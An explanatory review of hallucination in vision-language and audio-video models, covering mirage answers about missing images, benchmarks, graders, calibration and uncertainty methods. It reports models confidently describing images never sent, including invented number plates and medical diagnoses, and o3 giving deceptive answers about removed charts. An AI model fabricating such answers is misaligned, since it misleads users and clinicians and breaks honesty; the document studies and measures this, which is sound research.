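Asadi and colleagues note that a model may give a correct answer with careful reasoning without using the image at all. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signs of this in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They reworded each question four times and collected answers with and without the picture. They labelled an answer given with the picture "mirage-like" if, without the picture, the model gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if it said it could not answer.

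They then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the label from the model's internal activations. To keep the wording from giving the label away, they compared answers to different versions of the same question about the same picture. The basic probe was right 72% of the time for Ovis and 61% for Qwen, while a classifier given only the answers' text was right 65% and 52% of the time. The activations therefore contained some information about mirages that the text did not. Probes on the encoder and the connector detected no such signal, which suggests that these mirages arise in the language model.

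Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In the first, textual bias, the model answers from the question's wording and general knowledge. Asked for the colour of the kettle in our kitchen, it might answer "silver" because kettles often are. In the second, a spurious image, the model internally constructs false visual content, such as a silver kettle, and answers as if it had seen it.

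They support this distinction with a measure of how much the question alone helps the model:

Prior Harnessing Index = log P(correct answer | question) − log P(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge. If the logarithms are natural, this means the question made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans, the average was −0.41, so the question made the correct answer less probable. Mirage-like answers were also common on VQA-RAD, and the probes detected them more easily there than on the other tests. The researchers infer that the text gave the model too little information, and that it used invented visual content instead.

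The two kinds would need different remedies. Developers can reduce textual bias by removing or rewriting training and test questions that give away their answers. This would not help with a question such as "Is there evidence of pneumonia?", which contains no such clue. If the model constructs a false image of the lungs, developers would have to change its internal representations, for example by finding and suppressing the activations responsible.

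The evidence for two kinds is correlational, and Ben-Levi and colleagues call their account a hypothesis. They did not decode a false image from the activations or switch either mechanism off. Sorting the questions by whether a person could answer them from the text or would need the picture did not improve the probes either.

Training may encourage both habits. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* describes experiments that removed or replaced information essential to the answer during reinforcement learning. The resulting models sometimes matched or outperformed normally trained ones, so rewarding correct answers evidently does not guarantee that a model learns to use the picture.

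### Events in video

Software often passes only a sample of a video's frames to the model. Leng and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-4o ten evenly spaced frames from each video. In a one-minute clip, that leaves about six seconds between frames. If a cup falls and someone catches it between two frames, the model receives no image of it and can only infer it from the frames before and after.

Models can also mistake the order of events in a video. A video of someone sitting down contains much the same frames as a video of someone standing up, in reverse. A model that represents the content of each frame well but the order of the frames poorly will confuse the two. In their survey, Huang and colleagues attribute distorted and invented events to models' limited capacity to represent time and weak use of visual evidence.

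Language priors affect models' answers about events as well as objects. Leng and colleagues collected videos that contradict common sense, such as fish flying, and asked models about the ordinary version. Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly rejected 74% of false statements about objects but only 50% of those about events. Eight of the thirteen models did worse on events, four did better and one did equally badly on both. These questions concern whether something happened, so they do not measure errors about the order of events.

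### Sounds that the picture suggests

A model that receives both sound and pictures can wrongly infer the content of one from the other. In one of Leng and colleagues' videos, a person talks about a woodworking project while a hammer lies in view. The soundtrack contains only speech and birdsong, but models reported hammering. In another video, models reported seeing lightning when there was only the sound of thunder.

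The researchers tested whether the misleading source caused the error by degrading that source. The probability of a false yes fell as they blurred the hammer video, and it also fell when they added noise to the thunder. But blurring had increased the error in the finger-skateboarding clip, where the picture was the only evidence against a false expectation. These are causal tests, but each covers one example.

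Leng and colleagues' benchmark is broader, with 1,200 samples and 2,400 questions about whether something was visible or audible. All six models that could process both sound and video made more errors when the picture suggested an absent sound than when the sound suggested an absent object. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly denied 34% of the absent sounds and 82% of the absent objects. Leng and colleagues suspect that training data contain far more visual material than sound, but they did not test this.

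Sound alone also caused many errors. When tested on sounds missing from a recording, such as a bark where a dog only whimpers, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly identified only 14.5% as absent. These errors resemble the words Whisper invents in recordings without speech, because in both cases learned associations substitute for missing evidence.

Scores for present and absent sounds need to be read together. The open model GroundingGPT answered yes to every question about these recordings, which made it right about every sound that was present and wrong about every absent one. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current error rates.

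### Why image generators add what is typical

Suppose 70% of the kitchens in an image generator's training pictures contain a kettle. If the generator reproduces that proportion, it will draw a kettle in about 70% of kitchens when the prompt does not mention kettles. This is harmless if the user wanted any kitchen, but it is an error if the user asked the generator to extend a photograph of a real one.

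The training method explains the preference for typical details. When a diffusion model learns to predict noise, the penalty is usually the square of its error. The prediction with the lowest expected penalty is an average over all the images that fit the noisy picture and the prompt, and common features dominate this average. In the first steps of generation, the picture is almost pure noise, so many images fit. A vague shape then forms on the worktop. If it looks slightly like a kettle, images with kettles fit better at the next step, and the shape becomes a kettle.

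Sharpening a blurred face works in a similar way. Many different faces would produce the same blurred image, and the generator outputs one that is plausible given its training images. The blurred image doesn't contain enough information to tell whether that face is the right one.

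## How is hallucination measured, and do the tests require looking at the picture?

Researchers measure how often a model hallucinates by comparing its output with a trusted record of what the image or recording contains. The tests differ in their tasks and scoring methods. One weakness of many tests of vision-language models is that a model can do well on them without the picture.

### Counting absent objects in captions

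Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues published CHAIR, the oldest widely used test, in 2018. They used COCO, a collection of photographs in which people had labelled objects from 80 categories. A program picks out the objects that a caption mentions, treats synonyms as the same object, and looks them up in the record for that photograph. It then calculates two rates:

- CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned
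- CHAIRₛ = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

Suppose a model captions a photograph of a toaster and a bowl as "A toaster, a bowl and a cup on a worktop", and a photograph of a dog on a bench as "A dog on a bench". The captions mention five objects, and only the cup is absent, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/5, or 20%. One of the two captions mentions an absent object, so CHAIRₛ is 50%, and a developer could truthfully publish either figure.

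The caption "A kitchen" would score a perfect 0% on both measures because it names no listed object. Long captions tend to do worse on CHAIRₛ because they mention more things. CHAIR also ignores colours, positions, counts and any object outside the 80 categories. It would miss an invented kettle, for example, because kettles are not on the list. OpenCHAIR, a 2024 version, avoids the category limit by having a language model judge objects of any kind.

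### Yes-or-no questions about objects

In 2023, Li, Du and colleagues replaced captions with direct questions such as "Is there a cup in the image?" Half of the questions in their test, POPE, concern objects in the photograph and half concern absent ones. They chose the absent objects in three ways, which we can illustrate with the photograph of the toaster and bowl:

- Random sampling picks any absent object, perhaps a giraffe.
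- Popular sampling picks absent objects that are common in the whole collection, such as a chair.
- Adversarial sampling picks absent objects that often appear together with the ones in the photograph, perhaps an oven.

A model that answers yes for any common object would be right about the giraffe but wrong about the chair. A model that recognises a kitchen and answers based on what kitchens usually contain would be wrong about the oven. If a model's accuracy drops between the random and the adversarial questions, it probably relies on which objects usually appear together.

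A model that always answers yes gets half of the questions right. Its recall, the share of present objects it reports, is 100%, and its precision, the share of its yes answers that are correct, is 50%. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This model never uses the picture, yet its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 67%, which looks respectable. A POPE result therefore means little without the share of yes answers.

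POPE is now mainly of historical interest. In *ReactBench* (May 2026), Zhou and colleagues argue that such tests no longer challenge the best models, because their scenes are simple and their questions come in few formats.

### Edited photographs

Some tests ask the same question about two versions of a photograph. BEAF, from 2024, compares a model's answers before and after an edit removes an object. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer both times, so one answer must be wrong. It scores zero if it earns a point only when both answers are right.

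ReactBench has 4,678 images and about 50,000 questions. Besides the questions described earlier about erased objects, strange properties and counting, it has a task that shows the model two versions of a scene and asks it to find the change, such as a bench added beside a pond. The scenes contain more than 15 objects, and the object that changes fills less than a fifth of the picture. Prompting the models to reason step by step lowered accuracy on these questions from 79.9% to 73.7% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 54.0% to 41.9% for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

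For the overall score, Zhou and colleagues give short written answers half the weight because they are harder to guess, and split the rest between multiple-choice and yes/no questions. They average the results with and without step-by-step reasoning, then weight erased objects and counting at 30% each and the other two tasks at 20% each. Qwen3VL-32B-Thinking scored 65.3 out of 100, ahead of every other Qwen and InternVL model tested, but it had results only with reasoning, so its score is not strictly comparable with Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct's 61.9. All the models tested are open, so the results do not cover the leading commercial models.

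ReactBench counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, so its score combines miscounts with inventions. In the paper's printed examples of erased objects, the right answer is that the object is missing. A model that always gave that answer could do well on such questions without looking at the picture, unless the researchers also asked the same questions about the original photographs.

### Grading by another model

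None of these methods can mark a long free-form answer, such as a description of an X-ray. Developers often have a second model check each claim in the answer instead. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), which describes how the company tested the model, includes such a procedure for text answers. OpenAI's o3 model lists the factual claims in an answer. Other copies of o3 then use web searches to check the claims in batches of ten, and mark each as true, false or unsure. OpenAI also had people check a grader that it used on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and the people and the grader agreed on 75% of claims. Staff who examined the disagreements found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had.

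As with CHAIR's two rates, results depend on whether the measure counts false claims or answers with at least one false claim. OpenAI reports that, compared with GPT-4o, GPT-5's standard model had a 26% lower share of false claims and a 44% lower share of answers with a major error.

For answers about images, the grader also needs reliable information about the picture. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares several automatic measures with human judgements. A claim-by-claim measure that used language models as judges agreed with people in 62% of cases, whereas a single overall severity score from 0 to 10 agreed in 80%. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the figures were 0.29 and 0.55. The researchers infer that people judge an answer as a whole. Dividing an answer into claims may also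 introduce new mistakes.

Some graders mark the exact words that are wrong. In *HalluScope*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models to mark false passages in answers about images, assign each passage one of 12 error types and explain the error. One of their measures counts a marked passage as correct only if it overlaps the actual false passage by at least half. If the false words are "a silver kettle", marking "silver kettle" counts because it covers two of the three words, but marking only "silver" does not. By this measure, the new models reached an F1 score of 58% on a benchmark called MHALO, the best result in the comparison. Their F1 score for naming the type of error was 60% on the researchers' own test.

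These scores leave considerable room for error, and the training labels came from another model, Gemini 3 Pro, whose mistakes the graders may have learned. The explanations were still useful. When Jin and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the full diagnosis and let it try again, its accuracy rose from 68.8% to 81.2%.

### Fuzzing

Fixed tests become less informative once their questions enter the training data of new models. Zhou, Song and colleagues therefore borrowed fuzzing from software engineering, where testers feed a program altered inputs until it fails. They started with UniHall, a set of 2,170 questions about images. Their software added irrelevant text, false statements attributed to an authority, distracting backgrounds or extra images, and searched for the combinations that caused the most errors. The average prompt became about 17 times as long.

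The table shows hallucination rates before any fuzzing, for all questions and for two of the nine categories.

| Model | All questions | Questions it should refuse | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.0% | 68.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.8% | 82.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.7% | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 86.5% | 9.0% |

GPT-5.1's overall error rate of 26% combines a category with almost no errors and one in which most answers were wrong. Fuzzing raised GPT-5.2's overall rate from about 28% to 34%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 30% to 37%. These increases show that test scores can depend on tidy questions. They don't estimate error rates in everyday use, because the software selected alterations to cause errors.

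The rates may also be too low. In the formula as Zhou, Song and colleagues print it, an answer counts as hallucinated only if it matches a wrong answer that annotators listed in advance, so a false answer that nobody foresaw could go uncounted.

### Checking generated pictures against the prompt

Tests of image generators compare the picture with the prompt instead of a trusted record. CLIPScore, from 2021, uses the CLIP encoder to turn the picture and the text into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. It gives one score for the whole picture and is a poor guide to details. For the same picture, CLIP often gives similar scores to "a cup on a bowl" and "a bowl on a cup".

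TIFA, from 2023, uses a language model to turn the prompt into questions. For "an oval clock above a table", the questions might be whether there is a clock, whether it is oval, whether there is a table and whether the clock is above it. A vision-language model then answers them from the picture. If the clock is triangular but everything else is right, the picture scores 3 out of 4. GenEval, from the same year, uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions.

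The checker can hallucinate as well. If it answers from the question alone, it may confirm an oval clock whatever the picture shows. Researchers could measure this by asking it the same questions about a blank picture. Since the questions come from the prompt, they also don't test for additions, such as an unrequested cat on the table.

### Questions about pictures that nobody sent

In the Stanford Mirage study, published in March 2026, Asadi and colleagues asked models about blank or missing pictures. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, including medicine, maps, circuits and handwriting. Each question refers to an image, for example "What is the license plate number shown?", but the researchers sent no image and gave no hint that one was missing.

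GPT-5 then read every response and judged whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. For example, if 70 of the 200 responses mention a missing image or express uncertainty, the rate is 65%. The models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had an average rate of over 60%.

The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate, "BYR 3342", and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Such disagreements show that the details did not come from a shared memory of one well-known test image.

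Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction typical of evaluations: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Most models then described absent images 90–100% of the time. Chat apps did so less often than developer interfaces, which suggests that the apps have some protection. But when the researchers added "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt, the apps described absent images about as often as the developer interfaces did. A model could receive this kind of false statement if an upload fails after the software has recorded an attachment.

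The method probably overstates the rate somewhat. GPT-5 checked only whether a response mentioned a problem, so a general answer that described no picture would still count as a mirage. GPT-5 also judged its own answers along with the others. Neither problem could explain the invented number plates and tissue samples.

### Invented diagnoses

Gemini 3 Pro's melanoma diagnoses, mentioned earlier, come from a test in which Asadi and colleagues asked it about five types of medical image without providing any: a mole, a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart tracing and a tissue slide. They ran each request 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common in total. They included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

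This bias may partly come from the request, which stated that there was one attachment and asked for a final diagnosis. People also rarely write about normal scans, so training text may contain more about abnormal ones. The researchers tested this bias in only one model. Invented results can also be falsely reassuring. In an example from Phantom-0, GPT-5 wrote a complete report on a chest X-ray it had not been given, and said there was no acute abnormality.

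### How much of a score remains without the pictures

Asadi and colleagues next removed the images from six established benchmarks and compared each model's accuracy with its normal accuracy:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) in MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, without seeing any of the images. It scored 61.5% with them, so its mirage score, the first percentage divided by the second, was 71%. The average mirage score for each of the four models tested was between 70% and 80%. Averages for the six benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

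The researchers also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that the images added, which is equivalent to a mirage score above 50%. But their published counts for Gemini 3 Pro give scores of 47% on MicroVQA and 49% on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM. Unless those counts come from a different run, the statement is slightly too strong.

The mirage score also gives credit for lucky guesses. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, consists of 430 yes/no questions about scans. If a model got 75% right with the scans, tossing a coin without them would still produce a mirage score of 50/75, or 67%. We can correct for this by subtracting the accuracy expected by chance from the model's accuracy with and without the images. MicroVQA questions have five options, so chance is 20%, and GPT-5.1's corrected score is (43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20), or 57%.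 This means that more than half of its advantage over random guessing did not require the images.

Some questions can be answered from their text alone, for instance because they describe the patient's age and symptoms, and the benchmark may also be in a model's training data. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both benchmarks where Asadi and colleagues tried it.

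### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small, text-only model (Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters) on 100,000 ReXVQA questions and answers without the X-rays. On held-out questions, this "super-guesser" outperformed the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its written explanations also resembled those of models that were given the X-rays.

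Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training is unlikely to have included the test questions. However, it was then trained on 100,000 examples from the benchmark and learned patterns such as which options tend to be right for which wording. The radiologists had no such preparation. The result therefore reflects the benchmark rather than skill in radiology, and a high score on it is not evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

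### Guessing openly and guessing unawares

People who build benchmarks often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. They remove the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues tested this method with GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. On all three, accuracy was lower when they told the model to guess than when they left out the image without comment. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy was lower with the instruction to guess in 23 subjects, higher in five and equal in two.

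Screening by open guesses therefore misses some questions that can be answered without the image. MMMU-Pro filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 got 48% right without images, compared with 25% expected by chance.

The researchers suspect that a model uses different information when it behaves as if an image were present. Ben-Levi and colleagues later found some internal signs of this in smaller models. A simpler explanation is that an instruction to guess leads the model to reason less carefully. The comparison covers only one model and cannot show which explanation is correct.

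### B-Clean

As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which removes the questions that models can answer without looking. It has four steps:

1. Give every model under comparison the full benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them answers correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed ones, and also remove whatever it gets right.
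4. Test all the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images.

They applied it without the optional third step to three benchmarks. It removed 802 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions (77%), leaving 240.

| Model | Correct without images | Accuracy with images, all 1,042 questions | Accuracy with images, remaining 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 456 | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 468 | 63.5% | 22.1% |
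| Gemini 3 Pro | 335 | 68.8% | 23.2% |

The effect was smaller elsewhere. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 fell from 76.0% to 67.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 68% and moved ahead. The two models also changed places on MedXpertQA-MM. A buyer who relied on the published scores might therefore have picked the model that was worse at using the images.

It is tempting to conclude that 77% of MicroVQA is useless and that GPT-5.1 can really answer only 15% of its questions. Neither conclusion follows, because B-Clean also removes lucky guesses. Imagine a perfect benchmark with five options per question, where the text contains no clues at all. Each model would still guess right on 20% of the questions. If three models guess independently, the chance that at least one of them is right is

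1 − 0.8³ = 49%.

B-Clean would then discard about 508 of 1,042 flawless questions. With ten models, it would discard 89%. Real models often make the same guess, so the actual share would be lower. Still, some of the 802 questions B-Clean removed from MicroVQA were probably sound.

The filter also distorts accuracy on the questions it keeps. A model that ignores pictures and always gives the same answer to the same question would score 0%, because B-Clean removes every question that model got right. A model that also ignores pictures but picks at random each time would score about 20%, and so appear much better. GPT-5.1's 15.4% is 37 correct answers out of 240, fewer than the 48 that random picking would produce on average. The gap is small enough that it could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the filter had removed GPT-5.1's correct guesses and kept its wrong ones.

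Questions that are easy to guess may also be easy to answer from the picture. If so, the remaining 240 are harder than average. A better way to filter would be to ask a model each question several times without the image, with the options in a different order each time, and remove only the questions it answers correctly more often than chance.

Asadi and colleagues acknowledge part of this, warning against treating the B-Clean scores as absolute or comparing them with those of models that were not part of the filtering. They also do not claim that models never use images or that all high scores are invalid, and they say they have not identified the internal cause of mirages.

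### Replies and later results

The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, calls the study damning and connects it with earlier research that described vision-language models as blind. *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026) instead blames the benchmarks, whose questions let models infer the answers from text. The MicroVQA figures give this second reading some support, because GPT-5.1 gained 18 percentage points when it had the images, so it did use them. But poor benchmark design cannot explain the results on Phantom-0, because its questions have no right answer and a model should respond by asking for the picture.

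Other researchers have since found similar rates. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 samples from ten fields, including unrelated, blank and noisy pictures. The models gave mirage answers 57% to 75% of the time. Unrelated pictures are a realistic danger in hospitals, where software may attach the wrong patient's scan. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026), which measures usefulness as well as mirages, reports that after models were trained to refuse, their remaining errors were concentrated in cases where valid and wrong images were hard to tell apart.

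Developers' own results can look very different. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. Its older model o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning model. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing images and rewarded it for reporting that it could not complete them. Phantom-0 covers many more kinds of picture and counts any confident answer, so the two results do not necessarily conflict, but they suggest that a model that reports missing charts may still give confident answers about missing X-rays.

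The Mirage study tested models from 2025, and later system cards do not always allow a comparison. The vision tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure whether the models respond safely to prohibited requests that include images, not whether they read pictures correctly. The GPT-5.4 card also reports that the model was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for information that might be missing in conversations about health.

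Anthropic tests for missing inputs more directly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a set of 500 prompts that refer to absent attachments or contain unfilled placeholders. Because an attachment can also be a text document, the result is not a mirage rate for images.

### What an error rate can tell a buyer or a court

Suppose a supplier advertises that its model hallucinated in none of 200 test cases. If the cases resemble the buyer's own, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of producing no hallucinations in 200 cases. If they don't, the figure may be of little use. A single added sentence raised the mirage rates of most models to over 90%, so a model can behave very differently under a company's own instructions.

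The buyer also needs to know what the supplier counted. If 2% of claims are false and errors are independent, a report with 20 claims has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of containing at least one false claim. A rate that leaves out refused questions may hide how seldom the model answers. None of these rates shows whether the model was less confident when it was wrong.

A buyer can answer much of this with a trial on its own images, using the exact software and instructions it plans to deploy. The trial should include failed uploads and pictures from the wrong file. Repeating the same questions without pictures would show how much of the model's accuracy depends on them.

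An error rate cannot establish in court whether a particular output was false. If a model reported a fracture, someone has to compare the report with the X-ray. Even if the model's error rate is 1%, that report isn't necessarily 99% likely to be right, because the image may have been unusually difficult or may never have reached the model. A published test is better evidence of what was known about a type of error, and when. After March 2026, for example, a supplier of medical image software would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a model confidently reporting on a missing scan.

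## Can a model's confidence be trusted?

A confidence level is useful if it helps a user decide which answers to check. A chatbot will often state one, such as "90% sure", when asked, and developers can also compute one from the model's internal probabilities. A single answer is either right or wrong, so testing whether the confidence levels are reliable requires many answers.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

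A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Tan and colleagues measured calibration using expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, weighted by group size.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 |
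| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 |

ECE = 5/10 × 0.10 + 5/10 × 0.20 = 0.15

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence adds only 0.01 to the total, but a wrong one adds 0.81. For the same ten answers,

Brier score = (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225.

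Lower is better for both measures. If the model had stated 60% for all ten answers, its ECE would be zero, because six were right, but the user would have no idea which four to check. The original model was more useful despite being less well calibrated. The Brier score reflects this slightly, because it would rise to 0.24 if every answer were given 60%.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) shows the difference more clearly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The original model scores 0.71, while the one that always states 60% scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

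Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found this problem in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model that had to choose the right name for a photographed dish from four options. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% whatever the quality of the picture. On clear photographs it was right 99% of the time, so its ECE was low. When Ferdous badly reduced the resolution, its accuracy was 92%, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Confidence computed from the model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.95 on the same answers. Each condition had 100 photographs, so both AUROCs rest on only eight errors.

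### Fewer answers, fewer errors

Developers can use confidence to decide which questions a model should decline. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The original model in the example has 100% coverage and 40% risk. If it withheld every answer below 70% confidence, coverage would fall to 50% and risk to 20%, but it would withhold two correct answers.

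*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off for GPT-5 mini on text questions about obscure facts. Whenever the model declined to answer, the researchers made it guess, to find out how many of those questions it would have answered correctly.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, of answers given | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 97% | 53% | 99% |
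| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 82% |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 81% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 47% |

The I-CALM prompt asks the model for a confidence level, states the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and adds some principles of honesty. It did slightly worse than a simple cut-off for GPT-5 mini, but better on average across three models. Ordinary benchmark scoring favours the first row, but a user who would act on a wrong answer may prefer the last row.

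### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The simplest way to compute a confidence level is to combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Multiplying them penalises long answers, since two tokens at 90% give 81% but ten give 35%. Ferdous averaged them instead. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that token probabilities also mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about wording. If a model divides its probability evenly between "sofa", "couch" and "settee", no single word looks likely, even though the model strongly favours one object.

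*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that written reasoning can also distort these probabilities, making vision-language models overconfident. This is probably because the final answer repeats one already named in the reasoning, which gives it a high probability.

Developers can correct general overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They choose the constant that gives the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on questions with known answers. This makes all the probabilities more or less extreme together, so it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. It can also fail when conditions change. When Ferdous chose the constant using clear photographs, it raised the ECE on very dark ones from 0.65 to 0.76.

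Asking a model to state its confidence as a number requires no access to its probabilities, but the answers tend to bunch together. Ferdous cites research in which most were between 80% and 100%. Some small models rarely give a number. SmolVLM, the other model in Ferdous's study, usually gave only the name of the dish.

### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model is guessing, it may guess differently next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure of uncertainty about meaning:

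1. Ask the same question ten times, with random sampling switched on so that the answers can vary.
2. Use another language model to compare the answers. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Find the share p of the answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ p log p, over the groups.

In one published example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. If seven answers out of ten mean G12C and three mean G12D, the semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.61. If all ten mean the same thing, it is zero. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded answers would have an entropy of 2.30 in both cases.

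Across 30 combinations of text models and tasks, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping. The grouping is sometimes wrong. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, which made the model look uncertain about a date it had right.

*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on photographs taken by blind people and the questions they asked about them. Some cases had a poor photograph, some had a vague question, and some had a mismatch between the two, such as a question that could refer to several objects in the photograph. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, semantic entropy distinguished these three kinds of case from clear ones with AUROCs of 0.81, 0.83 and 0.75 respectively.

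These results may overstate how well the method works. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer length alone identified poor photographs better than semantic entropy did (0.78 against 0.67). The model refused to answer 46% of questions about poor photographs, so much of its uncertainty was already clear from the text. Wang and colleagues also altered pictures and questions so that some right answers became wrong. The change in a method's uncertainty score identified these new errors with a median AUROC of only 0.60.

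### Comparisons with a blank image

A model can repeat the same answer because it relies on a language prior and ignores the picture. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, describe a score that can detect this:

score = average log-probability of the claim's tokens with the image − the same average with a black image

If a photograph shows a bowl, the claim "there is a bowl" should become much less probable when the photograph is replaced with a black image. The probability of a claim about a kettle that the model invented should hardly change, so that claim's score will be close to zero.

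The score works poorly for positions, with an AUROC of 0.57 for claims about left and right. Removing the picture lowers the probabilities of "the cup is left of the bowl" and "the cup is right of the bowl" by about the same amount. Xu and colleagues instead compared the photograph with its mirror image, which reverses whether each claim is true. This raised the AUROC to 0.77.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, trained a probe to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. They used 20,000 questions, each with the real picture and with a black one. For questions the model had answered correctly, they penalised the probe unless its confidence was clearly higher with the real picture. Once trained, the probe needs only the real picture. Across five open models, it had an average ECE of 0.07 and an average AUROC of 0.79,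 the best of the eight methods they compared.

Wang and colleagues tested this probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It separated poor photographs from clear cases with an AUROC of 0.90, but its AUROC was only 0.54 when the picture and the question did not fit together. A probe that detects bad pictures may therefore miss an ambiguous question about a good one.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a score from any of these methods and adds a statistical guarantee. One version outputs a set of possible answers that contains the right one at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) points out that this guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but does not ensure that the sets are small. A set that lists every possible diagnosis, for example, always contains the right one but is too broad to be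 useful.

Xu and colleagues use a version that filters claims. They score a set of claims that people have already marked true or false, then look for the lowest cut-off at which the share of false claims among those that pass is below a target such as 5%, even after allowing for chance. If 100 claims pass and two are false, the observed rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, so the cut-off fails to meet the 5% target. The model may then assert only claims that score above the chosen cut-off.

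The filter can also withhold many true claims. In a test on claims about which objects a photograph showed, half of them false, it had to withhold 82% of the claims to bring the false share of the rest down to 5%. A perfect filter would have withheld only the false half, but this one also withheld about two-thirds of the true claims. The margin for chance increases this loss further.

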